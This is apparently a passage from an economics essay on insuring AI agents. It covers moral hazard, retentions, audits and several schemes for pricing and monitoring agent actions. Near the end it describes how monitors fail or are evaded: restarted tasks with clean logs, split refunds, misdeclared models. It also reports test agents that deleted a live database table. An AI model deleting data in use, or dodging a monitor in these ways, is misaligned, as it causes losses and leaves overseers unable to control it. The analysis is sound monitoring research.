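The prospect of a higher premium after a claim can help too. Parra and Winter find that repeated one-year policies improve incentives when firms also differ in ways the insurer can't see, because a year without claims then makes a firm look like a better risk. If hidden effort were the only problem, these policies would not improve incentives, because the insurer could not use last year's claims to predict next year's. For AI agents this incentive may be weak, since a clean record with last year's model is little help in predicting how this year's will perform, and many errors surface after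 renewal.

### Shavell's case for partial cover

Shavell developed the theory of partial cover in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (1979). His later article, *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000), applies it to a firm facing a 10% chance of a $100,000 liability. A $1,000 precaution would cut that chance to 7%, reducing the expected liability by $3,000.

If the insurer can see whether the firm takes the precaution, the firm buys full cover and takes the precaution, because doing so lowers its premium by $3,000. If the insurer can't see, a firm with full cover has no reason to spend $1,000 on the precaution, and its premium is $10,000. With only $60,000 of cover, the firm bears the other $40,000 of the loss. The precaution then saves it 3% × $40,000, or $1,200, so it spends the $1,000. The insurer can work this out, so it charges 7% of $60,000, or $4,200.

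Under partial cover, the firm pays $4,200 in premium and $1,000 for the precaution, and its uninsured losses average $2,800. The average total cost is $8,000, against $10,000 for full cover. However, the firm bears a 7% risk of losing $40,000. Shavell's example gives it wealth of $150,000 and measures its satisfaction by the square root of wealth, a common way to represent dislike of risk. On that measure, bearing the risk is as bad as adding a certain loss of about $210 to the $8,000, so partial cover is clearly better.

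Partial cover won't always be enough to make a firm take precautions. A precaution that costs $2,900 and prevents $3,000 of losses is worth taking, but the firm would take it only if it kept at least about 97% of the risk, and it may prefer to buy more cover and skip the precaution. Shavell concludes that firms with hidden precautions generally buy some cover and take some care, but less than would be ideal.

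His basic model assumes that victims always sue, that the firm is liable even if it was careful, and that it can pay for all the harm. It also assumes that premiums equal expected claims and that the firm dislikes risk. A large company with many shareholders may care little about a $40,000 loss. Such a company could easily accept a high retention, but it would then need some other reason to buy insurance. Parra and Winter suggest that companies often buy cover for the insurer's help in managing risk.

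Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. Shavell points out that nobody would pay $10,000 to insure carelessness that a $1,000 precaution would avoid. Firms still buy cover because courts make mistakes and employees slip up. He therefore expects policies to cover such slips but exclude harm from deliberate decisions, such as ignoring a safety regulation on purpose. By that reasoning, the retailer's insurer should be more willing to cover a clerk who overlooks a wrong charge than managers who quietly drop the checks they promised.

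In liability insurance, where the insurer usually runs the legal defence, a high retention also gives the insurer less reason to fight a claim, because it pays only part of it. Danzon (1985), in *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice*, gave this as part of the reason that doctors typically had almost complete cover, contrary to the usual theory. If the retailer keeps 42% of each loss, a $10,000 defence that would reduce a payout by $15,000 saves the insurer only $8,700, so the insurer won't fund it. The best retention is therefore lower for liability than for damage to the policyholder's own property.

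### When victims can prove only part of the harm

The 42% threshold also applies to an uninsured retailer whose victims can't prove all of the harm. If they can prove 30% of it, the checks save the retailer 30% of $240,000, or $72,000, so it won't spend $100,000 on them. If the retailer is insured, the share of the harm it bears is the share of each claim it pays multiplied by the share of the harm victims can prove. A retailer that pays 60% of each claim, and whose victims can prove 60% of the harm, bears only 36% of it, so it skips the checks even though each share is well above 42%.

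Catalini and colleagues likewise conclude that firms in general will spend too little on checking their agents when they bear only part of the harm those agents do. They call deploying unverified agents "privately rational" in such cases, because the firm keeps the gains while other people carry much of the risk.

Most firms can choose how much to check, so they may do some checking but too little. Suppose the retailer could raise the catch rate from 40% to 60% for $30,000, and from 60% to 80% for another $70,000. Each step prevents $120,000 of losses. The first step is worth its cost to a retailer that bears more than 25% of the harm, and the second only to one that bears more than 58%. A retailer that bears 42% would stop after the first step. An insurer that saw a reviewer in place might then think the problem was solved, even though the retailer had bought only the cheaper step.

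Checks can also produce evidence against the firm that pays for them. Suppose customers can prove half the harm now, but could prove 70% if the clerk kept notes on every transaction she reviewed. Without the checks, an uninsured retailer pays customers $180,000 a year. With the checks, it pays customers $84,000 and spends $100,000 on the checks, for a total of $184,000. The retailer therefore saves $4,000 a year by skipping the checks, even though they would prevent $240,000 of harm.

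### Using records as evidence of care

A retention works by making the retailer pay for bad results, even when nobody is at fault. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmstrom (1979) asked when an insurer, or anyone else who depends on another party's hidden effort, should use information about that effort in addition to the results. He calls the party making the effort the "agent", which here means the retailer, not its software.

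In his model, the outcome depends on effort and luck. Both sides agree on the odds, the retailer dislikes both risk and effort, and the contract can depend only on what both sides observe. If the insurer doesn't mind risk, the best contract satisfies this condition for each possible outcome:

1 ÷ U′ = λ + μ × (fₐ ÷ f)

U′ is the value to the retailer of one more dollar after that outcome. The probability of the outcome is f, and fₐ is how much that probability changes if the retailer takes slightly more care. The constants λ and μ are the weights on the retailer's welfare and on its incentive to be careful.

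The condition comes from weighing the effects of leaving the retailer one dollar better off after a particular outcome. This costs the insurer f on average. It raises the retailer's welfare by U′ × f, which is worth λ × U′ × f. It also changes the retailer's incentive to take care by U′ × fₐ, which is worth μ × U′ × fₐ. In the best contract, the cost equals the sum of these two values, and dividing by U′ × f gives the condition.

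Holmstrom proves that μ is above zero, so the retailer should end up with more money after outcomes that are more likely when it takes care, and less after other outcomes. The ratio fₐ ÷ f measures how strongly an outcome suggests care or carelessness. The insurer can already work out how a rational retailer will respond to the contract, so it learns nothing about the retailer's care from the outcome. But it still has to pay as if it were judging care from the outcome, because otherwise the retailer would have no reason to be careful.

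For the same reason, an ordinary deductible, a fixed sum that the policyholder pays on each claim, is the best kind of retention when care affects how often losses happen but not how large they are. A $200,000 loss is then no more a sign of carelessness than a $2,000 one, so making the retailer pay more for it would expose the retailer to more risk without giving it more reason to take care. Parra and Winter describe the opposite case, in which care affects only the size of losses and the best policy covers small losses in full but makes the policyholder share large ones. The retailer can take both kinds of precaution. A clerk who approves payments reduces the number of losses, while an alarm that stops a run of missed payments limits their size.

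Suppose the insurer can also see the result of a planted-error test. A careful retailer suffers a bad loss in 10% of months and passes the test 90% of the time, while a careless one suffers a bad loss in 30% of months and passes 40% of the time. The careless retailer is three times as likely to have a loss, but only 1.3 times as likely to have a loss and pass the test, and 18 times as likely to have a loss and fail it. After a loss, the retailer should pay a smaller retention if it passed the test, since the loss was probably bad luck, and a larger one if it failed.

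Holmstrom's main result is that such a signal can make both sides better off if and only if it carries information about effort that the outcome doesn't already provide. Even a very noisy signal can help. A certificate that careful and careless firms obtain equally easily is useless for this purpose. A signal can still help if the insurer collects it only in randomly chosen cases, or only after a bad outcome.

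The result assumes that information is free to collect and to write into the contract. Holmstrom notes that the result doesn't show how much a signal is worth. A signal may be worth almost nothing, and a simple policy may be unable to use one that a more elaborate policy could.

His proof deals with small changes in effort, but a retailer may be tempted to drop its checks altogether. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) gives a new condition for a signal to have value, which allows for such large changes.

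Firms can also produce the signal without the effort. If the insurer rewards long review times, clerks can leave each payment open on the screen for a minute while they do something else, and review times would stop being evidence of care. Catching a planted error is harder to fake, unless someone warns the clerk about it.

### Checking a reported loss

Shavell and Holmstrom assume that the insurer can see the loss but not how much care the policyholder took. In Townsend (1979), *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, the loss depends on luck alone, and only the policyholder knows how large it was unless someone pays to verify it.

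Townsend shows that the best contract without random audits has a cut-off below which the policyholder makes no claim and above which every loss is verified. The insurer can't let the payment vary with an unverified report, because the policyholder would always report whatever paid most. The policyholder will submit to verification only if the payment exceeds the cost of verifying the loss. If reconstructing what the retailer's agent did costs $3,000, the retailer will bear a $1,000 loss rather than claim for it.

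Townsend's model also produces a deductible, but there the reason is the cost of verifying claims. Better logs might cut the cost of reconstructing an incident from $3,000 to $300, which could let the insurer cover much smaller losses. The retailer would still have to bear 42% of each loss before it would pay for checks to prevent them. If the insurer lowered that share because claims had become easier to verify, the retailer might stop paying for the checks.

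Townsend's model assumes that verification is always correct, which is unrealistic for tracing an AI agent's failure through its log. Townsend also shows that verifying claims at random can be better than verifying every claim above a cut-off. For example, an insurer might audit one in five of the retailer's mid-sized claims and penalize exaggeration heavily enough to deter it.

In liability insurance, the injured customer provides some verification because she has to show what she lost. But she has no reason to understate the loss, and her bank statement can't show whether the AI agent or a clerk made the charge. If the policy covers only the agent's errors, the insurer may have to pay for an investigation even when everyone agrees on the amount.

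### When careful and careless firms pay the same price

Some firms are careless before they buy a policy, and a retention that changes behaviour after the sale may not solve the resulting adverse selection.

Suppose half of an insurer's applicants are careful firms, like the retailer with the extra checks, with expected losses of $120,000 a year. The other half are careless, like the retailer without the checks, with expected losses of $360,000. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge everyone the average, $240,000. If the careful firms would pay at most $180,000 for insurance, they decline, and the price rises to $360,000 because only careless firms remain. A single price would keep the careful firms only if no more than a quarter of applicants were careless.

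The reverse is possible, since a nervous manager may both check more and insure more. If firms with low retentions have more losses, an insurer can't tell from its claims whether they became careless after buying generous cover or bought it because they already knew their checks were poor. A higher retention would help in the first case, but in the second it might simply send them to a competitor.

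The traditional remedy, according to The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics, is to inspect applicants, as fire insurers inspect sprinklers. Inspecting how a firm oversees an AI agent is harder, and a questionnaire is a poor substitute if applicants misreport their precautions. In 2022, the cyber insurer Travelers sued an electronics manufacturer, International Control Services, to cancel its policy. Travelers alleged that the company had wrongly stated that it required a second login check for administrators' accounts, and that Travelers discovered this only while investigating a ransomware attack. The company agreed to the cancellation. One case can't show how common false answers are, but it does show that an insurer may not discover one until after an attack. If a liability policy were cancelled this way, injured customers could seek compensation only from the firm's own assets.

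Insurers may also be too optimistic about the firms they already cover. According to Trout and colleagues, nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. These results suggest that underwriters are too optimistic but don't prove it, because "adequate" is a lower standard than "mature" and the businesses surveyed may not be the ones those underwriters insure.

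### Whether insurers make their customers more careful

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, two law professors, argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers can sometimes make firms safer than government regulators could, because insurers are better at collecting and using information about risk. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they explain that insurers have a reason to do so, because once an insurer has the premium, it saves money whenever a precaution prevents a covered loss. An insurer that covered the retailer in full could pay the $100,000 for checks itself and still be $140,000 better off.

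That works only if the insurer can tell whether the clerk is really checking. The insurer may also keep the saving for only one year, because a retailer with a better record can ask a competitor for a lower price. In a favourable review, *Insurance as Safety Regulator*, Sharkey (2012) noted that some of Ben-Shahar and Logue's claims still needed empirical testing, and that insurers' influence probably varies a great deal between types of insurance.

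Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more sceptical. They see most of what insurers do about moral hazard as merely offsetting carelessness that the insurance itself encouraged. On this view, an insurer that persuades the retailer to return to an 80% catch rate has only restored the rate the retailer would have had without insurance. Trout lists other failures that sceptics have documented, including insurers that charged too little to win market share or encouraged policyholders to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information.

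Trout compares insured firms with uninsured ones to try to settle when each side is right. Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. This can happen where uninsured firms already take too little care, perhaps because they couldn't pay for the harm or because their managers are overconfident. Suppose the retailer's managers believe that the agent makes a quarter as many errors as it really does. They would expect the checks to save $60,000 and wouldn't buy them, even without insurance. An insurer that knew the true error rate and could see the checks would offer to cut the premium by $240,000 in return for them.

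An insurer can't correct every weakness in this way. If victims can prove only 30% of the harm, the checks save the insurer $72,000, so it has no more reason to ask for them than an uninsured retailer has to buy them. Shavell similarly argues that, under compulsory insurance, firms that often escape liability take too little care even if they have full cover from an insurer that can observe their care.

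Trout argues that whether an insurer uses the latitude it has depends on the kind of policyholder, risk and insurer, and the structure of the market. He expects the most from insurance against catastrophes that injure people other than the firm's customers, and the least from insurance against small risks and faulty products, where firms already have commercial reasons to be careful. For the leading AI developers, he recommends a law that would bring about a single specialised insurer for catastrophic losses, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. He doubts that one would form without government intervention.

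The retailer's refund errors are mostly small and fall mostly on its own customers, so by Trout's reasoning an insurer has less to add to market pressure. That pressure fails when customers don't notice an error or can't tell who caused it. But few of those customers will make a claim, so the insurer has little reason to supply the missing pressure.

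## Working out what monitoring is worth

An insurer that cannot see how carefully a business checks its agent can try monitoring. Monitoring can help the insurer set an accurate price, or it can directly prevent a loss by blocking a bad payment.

### Setting a fairer price or stopping the payment

Suppose the insurer installs software that records whether the retailer's clerk is checking payments. With the illustrative figures used before, the agent's expected loss is $360,000 a year without the extra checks and $120,000 with them. The insurer can now charge whichever figure applies. If the retailer continues without the checks, its premium becomes accurate, but its customers and suppliers are no safer. Losses fall only if the retailer decides to spend $100,000 on the checks to save $240,000 in premium.

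A monitor that can pause a payment doesn't depend on anyone's response to a premium, but it has to act before the payment goes through. A report on Monday about Friday's payments can't recover the money, though it can change the renewal price and may end a run of repeated errors.

### The break-even calculation

Suppose the retailer instead buys a monitor that pauses suspicious actions for a clerk to examine, and the monitor raises the catch rate from 40% to 80%. The yearly value is:

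net value = losses prevented + saving in risk load − running cost − cost of false alarms and delay

Like the extra checks, the monitor stops 12 more errors a year and prevents $240,000 of losses. That is the most the monitor could be worth, not counting any saving in the risk load. The remaining $120,000 of losses is still 2.4 times the $50,000 that the retailer's customers and suppliers faced under the weaker model. Returning to $50,000 would require the catch rate of about 92% calculated earlier.

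The retailer may also respond to the monitor by giving the agent more work:

| Actions a year | Loss without the monitor | Loss with the monitor | Losses prevented | Remaining loss compared with the original $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | The same |
| 3,000,000 (current) | $360,000 | $120,000 | $240,000 | 2.4 times |
| 9,000,000 | $1,080,000 | $360,000 | $720,000 | 7.2 times |

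If the retailer triples the agent's volume, the loss returns to $360,000, the same as before the retailer bought the monitor. The monitor now prevents three times as much loss, so a manager who looks only at losses prevented would think it was becoming more successful, even though the retailer's customers and suppliers would be no safer than before the purchase.

The opposite happens at low volume. With 1,250,000 actions a year, the monitor would fully offset the added risk by bringing the loss back to $50,000, but it would prevent only $100,000 in losses. If it cost $100,000 a year to run, the retailer would gain nothing by buying it.

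A single catch rate also doesn't show which errors the monitor stops. In the earlier breakdown, 20 of the agent's 30 errors would cost $2,500 each and ten would cost $34,000 each, and the existing checks catch 12 of the small ones. A monitor could bring the catch rate to 80% by catching the other eight small errors and four large ones, which would prevent $156,000 in losses and leave $204,000. Catching all ten large errors and two small ones would also bring the rate to 80%, but it would prevent $345,000 and leave $15,000, less than the original loss. The second monitor would also reduce the risk load much more, because it removes the losses that make a year unusually bad.

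If a retention or claims that victims can't prove would leave an insurer paying for only half of the harm, the monitor saves the insurer $120,000, and the insurer would contribute at most that much to the monitor's cost.

### False alarms and delay

The agent takes 3,000,000 actions a year and makes 30 harmful errors, so most of the actions that even a very accurate monitor stops will be correct. Suppose each false alarm costs $20 in a clerk's time and $15 in delay to a customer or supplier. If the monitor costs $100,000 a year to run, $140,000 of its annual value is left to cover false alarms. That is enough for 4,000 false alarms a year, or about one for every 750 actions.

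At that limit, the monitor would send the clerk 4,000 false alarms along with the 12 additional errors it finds. Anthropic's testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as they approved more requests, and the clerk may well do the same when more than 99% of her alarms are false. If she approved half of the 12 errors, the catch rate would be only 60% and the monitor would prevent $120,000 in losses. After the running cost, the retailer could then afford fewer than 600 false alarms.

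Delay can even cause the kind of loss the policy covers. A supplier whose correct invoice sits in a queue for two weeks may have to borrow, just as it would if the agent had failed to pay.

The retailer can reduce these costs by checking only the actions where errors are likely. Suppose, as in the earlier testing example, that one action in 1,000 is a disputed supplier invoice and that nearly all the harmful errors occur in these invoices. A clerk could review all 3,000 of them for $105,000 a year, at $35 each. If that raised the catch rate to 80%, it would prevent $240,000 in losses without any monitoring software, so a more sophisticated monitor is worth only what it adds to this simple rule.

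### Pricing an agent's work from its log

In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose using one monitor for both jobs. Their insurance would cover an "episode" (one task that an agent does for one customer) together with its trace, a log of the agent's actions. They argue that an insurer can't price the risk from the model's name alone, because the same database command may be harmless in a test system and ruinous at a bank.

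Their method gives every action a score for five things: how hard it is to undo, how much it affects, how uncertain the agent is, when it occurs, and how well the log could tie a loss to it. The first score multiplies the combined total of the others, so an action that only reads data scores zero. The method turns the scores into a chance of a claim and combines that with the value of the customer's assets and the policy's terms. The premium is then:

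premium = (1 + loading) × expected loss + tail weight × average loss in the worst 5% of cases

The second part is a risk load. With a tail weight of 0.3, a monitor that cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by $100,000 would lower the premium by $30,000, on top of any reduction from lower expected loss.

In one worked example, a coding agent repairs a program and then converts a company's live database. Eight of its ten steps only read or test things and score zero. The conversion scores highest because the agent overwrites live records without a trial run. The estimated chance of failure is 22.1% and the amount at stake is $29,200, so the expected loss is $6,453. The worst-case average is $18,327. The premium is the expected loss plus a 5% loading, 30% of the worst-case average, and a $50 fee, for a total of $12,324.

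Few businesses would pay 42% of the amount at stake to insure one job. A review is much cheaper. Xu and colleagues say the business should intervene if the expected reduction in claims is at least as large as the added cost. They assume that an engineer's review costs $80, so it would be worthwhile here if it prevented even 2% of the expected loss.

The retailer could apply the same rule to its payments. Suppose a $35 review stops 80% of the errors it examines. For a payment that could lose $20,000, the review is worthwhile if the chance of error is above 0.22%. For a $200 refund, the chance would have to exceed 22%, and for a $15 refund the review is never worthwhile. Since the agent's average error rate is one in 100,000, even the $20,000 payment would have to be over 200 times more likely to be wrong than the average action to justify a review.

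A live monitor must also make this judgement before the damage is done. In the database example, the system raises an alarm when the estimated chance of failure passes 15% during an action that is hard to undo. The conversion triggers the alarm because the estimate jumps from 5.9% to 22.6%. But this calculation takes only the worst action as the dangerous "tail" of the log, while the stated method averages the worst fifth, which would be two actions out of ten. That gives an estimate of about 13%, so the alarm would not go off and the most dangerous step might go unreviewed.

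### How far to trust the results

Xu and colleagues first tested their prices on 25,000 simulated episodes. A single flat price for every task differed from the correct expected loss by $17,700 on average, while prices based on the trace differed by $569.

Most of that improvement came from how the test was built. The simulator gave each episode a hidden chance of failure, then produced most of the trace scores by adding a little random noise to it. The "correct" loss was that same hidden chance multiplied by a fixed average cost for the type of task, so the method was largely estimating a number from noisy copies of it. The test used no losses that an insurer had actually paid, and it could not show whether real traces contain the same information.

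In the simulation, a flat price also overcharged customers with low-risk tasks by $17,000 to $20,000 an episode and undercharged those with financial tasks by up to $55,000. Under its assumptions, financial tasks had a 15% chance of a $501,000 loss, or about $75,000 an episode on average, while the other three types averaged between about $300 and $3,000. Comparing these averages with a flat price near $20,000 gives almost exactly the same overcharges and undercharges, without any traces. An insurer could therefore remove most of the unfairness by asking what the agent is for.

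The second test is better because the agents' actions were real. It used 1,000 traces from SWE-smith, a collection of coding tasks and agents' attempts at them. Pricing alone left the worst losses unchanged, but reviewing some episodes reduced them:

| Episodes reviewed | Share reviewed | Average loss in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | About $11,000 |
| Any that use a listed dangerous tool | 25.7% | $5,018 |
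| Those that a panel of AI reviewers picks | 51.3% | About $3,100 |
| Those where the expected saving exceeds the cost of review | 18.8% | $3,069 |

The method cut the worst losses by 72% and needed far fewer reviews than the AI panel. It is reasonable to conclude that weighing the stakes against the cost of a review works better than a list of forbidden tools. The 72% figure deserves less confidence, because the method's own rules assigned the dollar losses. The same estimates were therefore used to choose which episodes to review and to measure how well that choice worked. The researchers also assumed how much of a loss a review would prevent, and experiments with real reviewers suggest that this can be disappointingly little.

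An expert audited 300 of the loss labels and left 295 unchanged. However, the expert was reviewing pre-filled suggestions, and fully agreed with the reasoning behind the loss in only 53.7% of cases and partly agreed in the rest. The audit is evidence that the labels are plausible, but Xu and colleagues accept that this doesn't show the amounts are right.

The method was modestly successful at ranking real failures. On 5,000 SWE-smith traces, its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, was 0.637. Guessing would score 0.5. A neural network trained on the sequence of tools scored 0.676, but its ratings would be harder to explain to a customer disputing a bill.

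The basic risk score, which the premium formula uses, reached only 0.548 on its own. Xu and colleagues describe converting that score into a probability with a two-parameter curve. This curve can stretch the scores or reverse their order but can't otherwise change their ranking, so it doesn't explain the rise to 0.637.

An AUC of 0.637 is far too low for a monitor that has to find the retailer's rare errors. If the scores of good and bad actions follow bell curves of equal width, reviewing the riskiest 19% of actions would find only about 35% of the errors. To catch two-thirds of the 18 errors that now get through, the monitor would have to flag nearly half of all actions, or 1.4 million a year. At $35 each, the reviews would cost about $50 million. Finding the same errors with only 4,000 false alarms would require an AUC of about 0.99.

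This comparison is somewhat unfair to the method, which is meant to find expensive failures, because AUC counts every failure equally. But a failed coding task is also a poor stand-in for an insurance claim. In a small test on customer-service tasks, the relationship between risk and failure could reverse. Agents that took few actions sometimes failed because a rule had blocked them, so some low-risk traces came from failed tasks. An insurer would need to test the method on refunds and supplier payments before relying on it for them.

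### Auditing the people who catch the errors

An insurer can also monitor the people who supervise an AI system. Bauer models a professional firm, such as a radiology practice, whose clients can't tell from a polished report whether anyone there could spot the AI's mistakes. The firm can guarantee to pay a fixed sum if an error gets through and the client can prove it. Careful firms expect to pay less often, so the guarantee costs them less. It certifies their skill if only careful firms can afford to offer it.

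Suppose a careful firm has a 2% chance of having to pay on a job and a careless one 8%. Each has $100,000 of its own capital. An insurer can add $900,000, which would let them guarantee $1 million, with the insurer paying 90% of any claim. Clients pay for the expected value of the guarantee and also pay an extra fee for a firm they believe to be careful. The extra fee is higher on more important jobs. Leaving out expenses, and supposing that half of all firms are careful, the costs for one job are:

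| Arrangement | Guarantee | Careful firm's net cost | Careless firm's net cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $100,000 | $0 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Insurer doesn't audit | $1,000,000 | $27,000 | $33,000 | $6,000 |
| Insurer audits perfectly | $1,000,000 | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

The guarantee separates the two kinds of firm only when the extra fee falls between their net costs. Without insurance, it does so for fees of up to $6,000. An insurer that doesn't audit makes the guarantee ten times larger but no harder to fake. It has to charge both firms the same $45,000 premium, so they differ only in what they expect to pay themselves. Their share of the larger guarantee is still $100,000, so that difference is still 6% of $100,000, or $6,000.

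It has also moved the range upwards, because the careful firm now pays for the careless firm's risk as well as its own. The guarantee works for jobs with an extra fee of $27,000 to $33,000. A firm could offer smaller guarantees for smaller jobs, but none would sort firms over a range wider than $6,000.

With a perfect audit, the careless firm pays $72,000 in premium and the careful one $18,000, so the range becomes ten times as wide. A less accurate audit has part of the effect:

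width of range = difference in chance of paying × (firm's capital + audit accuracy × insurer's capital)

If the audit identifies the firm's type half the time, the range is 6% × ($100,000 + 0.5 × $900,000), or $33,000. Bauer's full formula also multiplies the insurer's part by the premium loading. A large policy limit shows someone dealing with the retailer that money will be available for a proven claim, but not that anyone is checking the agent well, unless the insurer has looked into it.

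Bauer also finds that stronger AI systems narrow the range, because in the model they help careless firms make up for their lack of skill. If careless firms' chance of having to pay fell from 8% to 3%, the range would shrink from $6,000 to $1,000 without insurance and from $60,000 to $10,000 with a perfect audit. Every guarantee also has a fixed cost, which small jobs no longer cover once clients will pay only a little more for a careful firm. Insurance changes the cost of a guarantee but doesn't affect how much the firms differ, so it can't fix this problem.

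Real improvements may not work this way. If a stronger system eliminates the easy mistakes but not the subtle ones, careful firms might be the only ones able to catch the rest, and the gap between careful and careless firms could widen. A narrower gap is also partly good news, because clients need a certificate less when careless firms do less harm.

An insurer may not want to carry out a valuable audit. Without an audit, the careful firm pays $45,000 for cover that costs the insurer $18,000 on average. An audit would eliminate that $27,000 margin and would itself cost money. Bauer concludes that an insurer acting alone would do no auditing, although the firm and its clients would gain from some. Competition should weaken this result, because a rival that audits could offer careful firms a lower price. In the model, publishing every audit doesn't fully solve the problem either, because clients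 who can read the results have less reason to pay for a guarantee.

The model contains no data on real firms, and Bauer's numerical scenarios are not estimates. The model allows only one guarantee or none on each job, and assumes that audits have no systematic bias. It shows that a guarantee could separate the firms, but an outcome in which nobody offers one may be equally stable. Bauer warns that an insurer's audit that uses the same AI models as the firm's work may miss the same errors.

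### Pricing each action before it happens

The methods so far price a whole task or a whole firm. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, sets a price on each action before the agent takes it. For the retailer, a $900 refund would go through these steps:

1. The agent proposes the refund but has no direct access to the payment system.
2. The control system classifies it as a large payment and looks up a safe default, such as a draft that waits for a clerk's approval.
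3. It estimates how much more the refund could lose than the draft would, and adds a safety margin. This sum is the reserve.
4. If the reserve fits within a fixed budget, the system deducts it and pays the refund. Otherwise, it saves the draft.
5. If the customer's records change between the quote and the payment, the system has to price the refund again.

A fixed limit on each refund has no memory. The budget does, so an agent that has already taken many risks has less freedom to take another. Chen tested the idea on five simulated customer-service cases, counting both wrongful refunds and wrongful refusals as losses:

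| Risk budget | Authority the agent could use | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | $13 |
| 200 | 40% | $42 |
| 400 | 63% | $52 |
| 700 | 77% | $147 |
| 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

An ordinary fixed limit let the agent use about 75% of its authority and lost $287, almost as much as having no control. The budget of 700 let it use slightly more and lost about half as much. With this kind of budget, raising the share of authority used from 40% to 63% added only $10 of losses, but raising it from 63% to 77% added another $95.

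The simulation is less useful for deciding how cautious to be. It penalises wrongful refusals, but the lowest loss in the table still comes from withholding 80% of the agent's authority. The loss figures leave out the value of the work the agent could have done, which is why the retailer bought the agent. The exact amounts also matter little because there are only five cases, all invented.

Chen also ran three real models on a live database, in a setup that could lead an agent to delete a table that was still in use. A small budget prevented the losses in all 30 trials that used it. But a budget protects a business only against losses larger than the limit it sets. When the budget was just large enough to cover the deletion, two of the models deleted the table every time and the third did so in two runs out of five.

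The framework guarantees that total losses will stay within total reserves with a chosen probability, provided that each reserve is reliable. That condition becomes very hard to meet when there are many actions. Suppose the retailer needed a price for 300,000 actions a year and wanted 95% confidence for the whole year. If it spread the permitted 5% chance of failure evenly across those actions, each reserve could have at most a one in six million chance of being too small. The retailer could not confirm such a low rate from its own records, so the guarantee would depend largely on the assumptions behind the estimates.

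### How a business could game the monitor

Once a monitor affects the premium, a business can save money by looking safer than it is. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, identifies five ways to do it and suggests a contract term for each:

| What the business does | Contract term |
|---|---|
| Splits one large action into small ones | Price the running total |
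| Spreads the action across accounts or sessions | Add up everything under the same owner |
| Chooses a riskier "safe default" after seeing the price, so that the action looks less dangerous by comparison | Fix the default in advance |
| Uses an agent whose requests often fail before the monitor can price them | Charge a fee and send failures to a person |
| Declares one model and runs another | Check the model's behaviour and penalise a mismatch |

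In an example of the second, a business sends $1,000 of refunds through ten sessions of $100 each. If the contract charges nothing on the first $100 in each session, the business pays nothing. If the contract charges 50% of the total across sessions, the business pays $500 however it divides the refunds. A system that prices each small refund as it arrives may pay several before the budget runs out, so Chen's earlier paper adds a rule that prices the whole group before any refund goes through.

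Failed requests can mislead even an honest insurer. If a monitor records no dangerous payments, the agent may be safe, or it may be unable to fill in a form correctly. In Chen's larger test of the model Kimi K2.5, about 36% of the output was invalid. Counting those failures as safe would reward a business for using a less reliable agent whenever the charge it avoids exceeds the value of a successful action plus the cost of the failure.

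For false declarations, the smallest penalty that removes the temptation is:

penalty = gain from the false declaration ÷ chance of detection

Suppose the retailer has full cover at the $120,000 premium for careful firms, then secretly stops doing its checks, which saves it $100,000. If the insurer has a 20% chance of finding out, the penalty must be at least $500,000 to deter this. At a 2% chance, it must be at least $5 million, which the retailer may be unable to pay and a court may be unwilling to enforce. If the insurer can never find out, no penalty will work. Improving detection is therefore usually more realistic than raising the penalty.

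Chen proves that these terms work together, but only against the five listed methods and only if the business runs one fixed model throughout the period. A supplier that updates its model every few weeks would break that condition, even if nobody intended to cheat. Xu and colleagues point out another method, stopping a task just after an alarm and restarting it with a clean log. They suggest charging for the restarted task at the risk level that set off the alarm. Chen also acknowledges that a contract can be impossible to game and still cover a dangerous agent.

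### Deciding whether to buy a monitor

A business or insurer can combine these calculations as follows:

1. Find out whether the monitor can stop an action in time. If it can't, count only the losses it would prevent by ending a run of errors or by changing how the business behaves.
2. Measure the catch rate with planted errors, first with the existing checks alone and then with the monitor added. Keep separate rates for small and large losses.
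3. Multiply the additional errors caught by what they would have cost. Add a saving in the risk load only if the monitor stops some of the largest losses.
4. Run the monitor on ordinary work for several weeks without letting it block anything, and count the false alarms. Include the clerk's time, the delay and any claims that the delay could cause.
5. Compare the result with the best simple alternative, such as reviewing every disputed invoice or lowering the payment limit.
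6. Work out how much of the saving each party receives. If the insurer gains most of it, a premium discount may be needed to persuade the business to buy.
7. Separately, compare the remaining expected loss with the loss before the system became more capable, using the volume of work planned for the coming year.

For the retailer, suppose the fourth step shows 1,500 false alarms a year, costing $52,500. The monitor's net value is then $240,000 − $100,000 − $52,500, or $87,500, so it is worth buying if reviewing the disputed invoices is impractical. But the last step shows that the expected loss is still $120,000, above its original level. To restore the original risk, managers must also cut the agent's work to 1,250,000 actions, reduce the average loss to about $8,300, or find a monitor that catches more of the large errors.

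### Signs that a monitor is failing

The number of alarms may fall because the agent has improved or because its mistakes no longer resemble the ones the monitor can detect. A random sample of approved actions won't show the retailer which is true, because only six errors get through each year among 3,000,000 actions. The retailer can learn much more by planting new errors and by checking actions against bank statements and warehouse scans.

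A claim over an action that the monitor approved is worth investigating even if the sum is small. One such claim may result from an ordinary miss, but several with the same cause suggest that the monitor tends to miss errors of that kind and may already have let through others that nobody has reported.

The people who handle the alarms may fail first. Two warning signs are hasty approvals and a queue that is longer each Friday than it was on Monday. When the queue keeps growing, the measured catch rate no longer describes what happens to a flagged payment. A monitor that automatically releases payments when the queue is full is especially dangerous, because it stops protecting the retailer on its busiest days.

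Other signs appear in the transactions. A cluster of refunds just under the review limit may mean that staff, customers or the agent have found a way to avoid review. A rise in failed requests, missing log entries or restarted tasks means that the monitor is covering less of the agent's work. So does a jump in total payments without a matching rise in the number the monitor has examined. That gap may be the only sign of a new payment route that nobody connected to the monitor.

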